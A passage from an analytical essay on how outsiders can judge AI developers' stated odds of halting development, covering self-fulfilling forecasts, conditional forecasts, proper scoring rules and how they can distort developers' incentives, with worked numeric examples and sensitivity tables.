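A statement can also be partly self-fulfilling. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models this with a formula in which the outcome drifts towards the forecast:

*actual odds = a × stated odds + (1 − a) × original odds.*

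With original odds of 40% and *a* equal to 0.5, saying "70 percent" raises the actual chance of halting to 55%. The honest number is again 40%. An outsider who knows only that the developer overstated its odds can't tell whether the actual chance is now 25% or 55% without working out who is likely to react and how.

Sometimes more than one stated probability would prove accurate if announced. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if they think others will, and under the example's formula, predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once readers had seen them. A halt might work the same way if several developers would each stop only if they expected the others to. A developer could then honestly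 state either 10% or 90%, and its choice would help determine what happened.

In other cases, no number the developer could state would be accurate. Suppose the regulator withdraws its inspectors whenever the stated odds are above 50%, and the developer halts 70% of the time with inspectors and 30% of the time without them. Any stated number above 50% makes the true chance 30%, and any other number makes it 70%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes the same problem with Covid-19 forecasts. A forecast of many cases leads the government to impose social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few cases leads it to do nothing, and cases rise.

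Their solution is a conditional forecast. The developer can say "70 percent if the inspectors stay and 30 percent if they leave", which remains true whatever the regulator decides. This is also more useful to the regulator than a single number, because it shows how much the inspectors change the odds. But the conditions have to cover every way the statement could affect the outcome. If rivals also react to it, the developer has to state its odds for each of their possible reactions.

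### Scoring a developer that controls the outcome

One way to make forecasters careful is to score them afterwards. A common method is the quadratic score, which is 1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). A weather forecaster who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain does best by saying so. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster states *s*, the expected score is

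*1 − (s − q)² − q(1 − q).*

The first squared term measures dishonesty or error, and stating the true chance removes it. The last term measures how unpredictable the event is. Unlike a weather forecaster, a developer forecasting its own halt can reduce this term. It gets a perfect score if it says "0 percent" and doesn't halt, or says "100 percent" and halts. An honest developer that says "60 percent" and halts 60% of the time has an expected score of only 0.76.

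A developer with a perfect record of predicting whether it will halt may have shown only that it can do what it said. If halting is expensive, the cheapest way to get that record is to say "0 percent" and never halt.

Scoring can also distort what developers do. Suppose an earnest developer finds a halt worthwhile in 60% of cases where the trigger occurs, and an opportunist in 10%. Either type gets a payoff of 5 from a worthwhile halt and −2 from a pointless one. Outsiders then offer a reward of 10 times the quadratic score.

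| | Earnest developer | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|
| States its original odds and halts only when worthwhile | 10.6 | 9.6 |
| Says "100 percent" and always halts | 12.2 | 8.7 |
| Says "0 percent" and never halts | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The earnest developer does best by always halting, and the opportunist by never halting. Outsiders now get perfectly accurate forecasts. With one earnest developer for every four opportunists, the overall chance of a halt stays at 20%. But 40% of the halts are pointless, and opportunists no longer halt even when they would have done so without the reward.

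In *Predicting Own Action*, Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014) studied this kind of reward for workers who predict when they will do a job. They proved that the reward leads workers to act as they predicted if and only if it is a strictly proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster who can't influence the event does best only by reporting their true odds. In their example, a worker can photograph a place by day or at night, and prefers day if it is sunny and night if it rains, which has a 10% chance of happening. With a maximum reward of 5, the worker does best by predicting a 90% chance of daytime and waiting until night if it rains. With a maximum of 10, the worker does better by promising daytime for certain and taking the photograph then even if it rains.

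Rewards may have to be large to keep a developer honest, because it also benefits from being trusted. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) addresses this problem for experts who care about the decision their forecast informs, such as hiring committees. Suppose trust is worth 10 to an opportunist, which can gain it by stating a 70% chance of halting when the true chance is 10%. If the trigger occurs, the exaggeration lowers its expected score by 0.6², or 0.36. If the trigger has only a 10% chance of occurring, the reward would have to be about 280 times the score to deter the lie. In the table above, a reward of only 10 times the score was enough to distort both types' behavior.

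The problem arises even when the forecaster has only partial control. In Chan's model, suppose the original odds are 20% and the forecast has a small influence (*a* is 0.2). The forecaster gets the highest quadratic score by saying "10 percent", which lowers the actual chance to 18%. Saying "20 percent" would be more accurate, but the lower forecast makes the event easier to predict. An earlier post from Oesterheld's project, *proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, compares this to a trader who has bet on an event and may be willing to make further bets at a loss if they make the event more likely.

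Conditional forecasts don't fully solve the scoring problem. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that also applies to halting. Suppose a regulator can appoint an auditor or let the developer police itself, and will choose whichever makes a halt more likely. The true odds of a halt are 50% with an auditor and 25% without. If the developer reports both truthfully, the regulator appoints the auditor and the developer's expected squared error is 0.25. If it reports 25% without an auditor but falsely claims 20% with one, the regulator lets it police itself, and its expected error falls to 0.19. Nobody can test the false forecast because the regulator never appoints an auditor. Outsiders should be similarly wary of a developer that predicts terrible results from a rule if that prediction keeps anyone from trying the rule.

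Chan's proposed remedy is to pay forecasters a fixed amount and penalize them if an audit finds that they misreported their beliefs, so that they gain nothing by making the event more predictable. An auditor could compare a developer's public number with its internal documents. This would catch a company that said "70 percent" in public and "10 percent" to its board, but not one that had never made an honest estimate.

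Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring only the error and leaving out the part of the score that measures unpredictability. Suppose one developer says it will pause work after 60% of serious security alerts, and does so after 12 out of 20. Another says 0% and never pauses. The second gets a better ordinary quadratic score, but the two do about equally well on error alone. Scoring only the error requires at least two comparable outcomes and works better with many, so it would suit frequent small halts, such as those under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts, better than a single six-month halt.

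Another remedy is to have forecasters compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that scoring two or more forecasters jointly can make honesty their best strategy. If each forecaster's reward is their own score minus their rival's, making the event easier to predict helps both equally, so neither gains by it. This could work for two outside evaluators who forecast whether a developer will halt. It wouldn't work if the developer were one of the forecasters, because it could say "100 percent", halt, and beat a rival who had honestly said "60 percent". Oesterheld and colleagues also find that prediction markets give nearly accurate odds if each trader is small, so a market would also have to exclude the developer's executives.

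Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, looked for ways to reward accurate forecasts without making it profitable to cause harm so that a forecast comes true. Without such a rule, an employee who had predicted that a project would be late might sabotage it. One approach for halts is to subtract 1 from the quadratic score whenever the developer carries on. A developer that says "100 percent" and halts then gets 1, while one that says "0 percent" and carries on gets 0. But this rewards developers for halting, whether or not the halt is useful. Shi and colleagues also find that rules of this kind require overpaying the forecaster.

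### How much depends on the guesses

The strongest objection to the procedure is that its inputs are guesses. Nobody has counted how many opportunists would say "70 percent", and nobody can observe who is an opportunist. Two outsiders could start from the same statement, choose different likelihoods, and each report a precise answer that supports what they already believed.

Outsiders can try a range of inputs and see which conclusions hold across it. The table fixes the halting probabilities at 60% and 10%, and varies the initial share of earnest developers and the statement's likelihood ratio.

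| Share of developers that are earnest | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 17% | 23% | 35% |
| 20% | 20% | 24% | 31% | 45% |
| 40% | 30% | 35% | 43% | 53% |

The estimates run from 15% to 53%, too wide a range to quote a single figure with confidence. A statement with a ratio of 1.5 adds only two to five percentage points in every row, so the estimate depends more on how many developers one assumes are earnest than on the statement.

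The probability that each type of developer halts is uncertain too. For the free statement of "70 percent" in the main example, the estimated chance of halting is 12% if earnest developers halt 40% of the time and opportunists 2%. It is 36% if those rates are 80% and 20%. Even the higher estimate is only about half of what the developer claimed.

Experiments can help narrow the range of plausible likelihood ratios, which were about 1.5 for cheap talk in the experiments on market entry and 1.7 in those on the prisoner's dilemma. AI developers may behave differently from students playing for small sums, but an outsider who assigns a ratio of 9 to a developer's cheap talk should explain why it is so much more informative. Outsiders should also write down their likelihoods before the developer speaks, since afterwards they may be tempted to choose ones that fit their impression of the speaker.

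An outsider can also work backward from the decision. The regulator in the earlier examples relied on a developer only if it thought a halt was more likely than not. To reach that point, it would have to go from 20% to 80% sure that the developer was earnest, which requires a likelihood ratio of 16. The regulator can judge, without knowing the exact ratio, that an earnest developer isn't 16 times as likely as an opportunist to say "70 percent" in an interview.

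The guesses matter more for costly statements. Lowering the assumed share of opportunists willing to make a free statement from 60% to 50% raises the estimate by only about two points. Raising the assumed share willing to make a costly one from 10% to 30% lowers the estimate from 45% to 31%. An outsider with limited time should therefore spend most of it finding out how much the statement would have cost a developer that didn't mean it.
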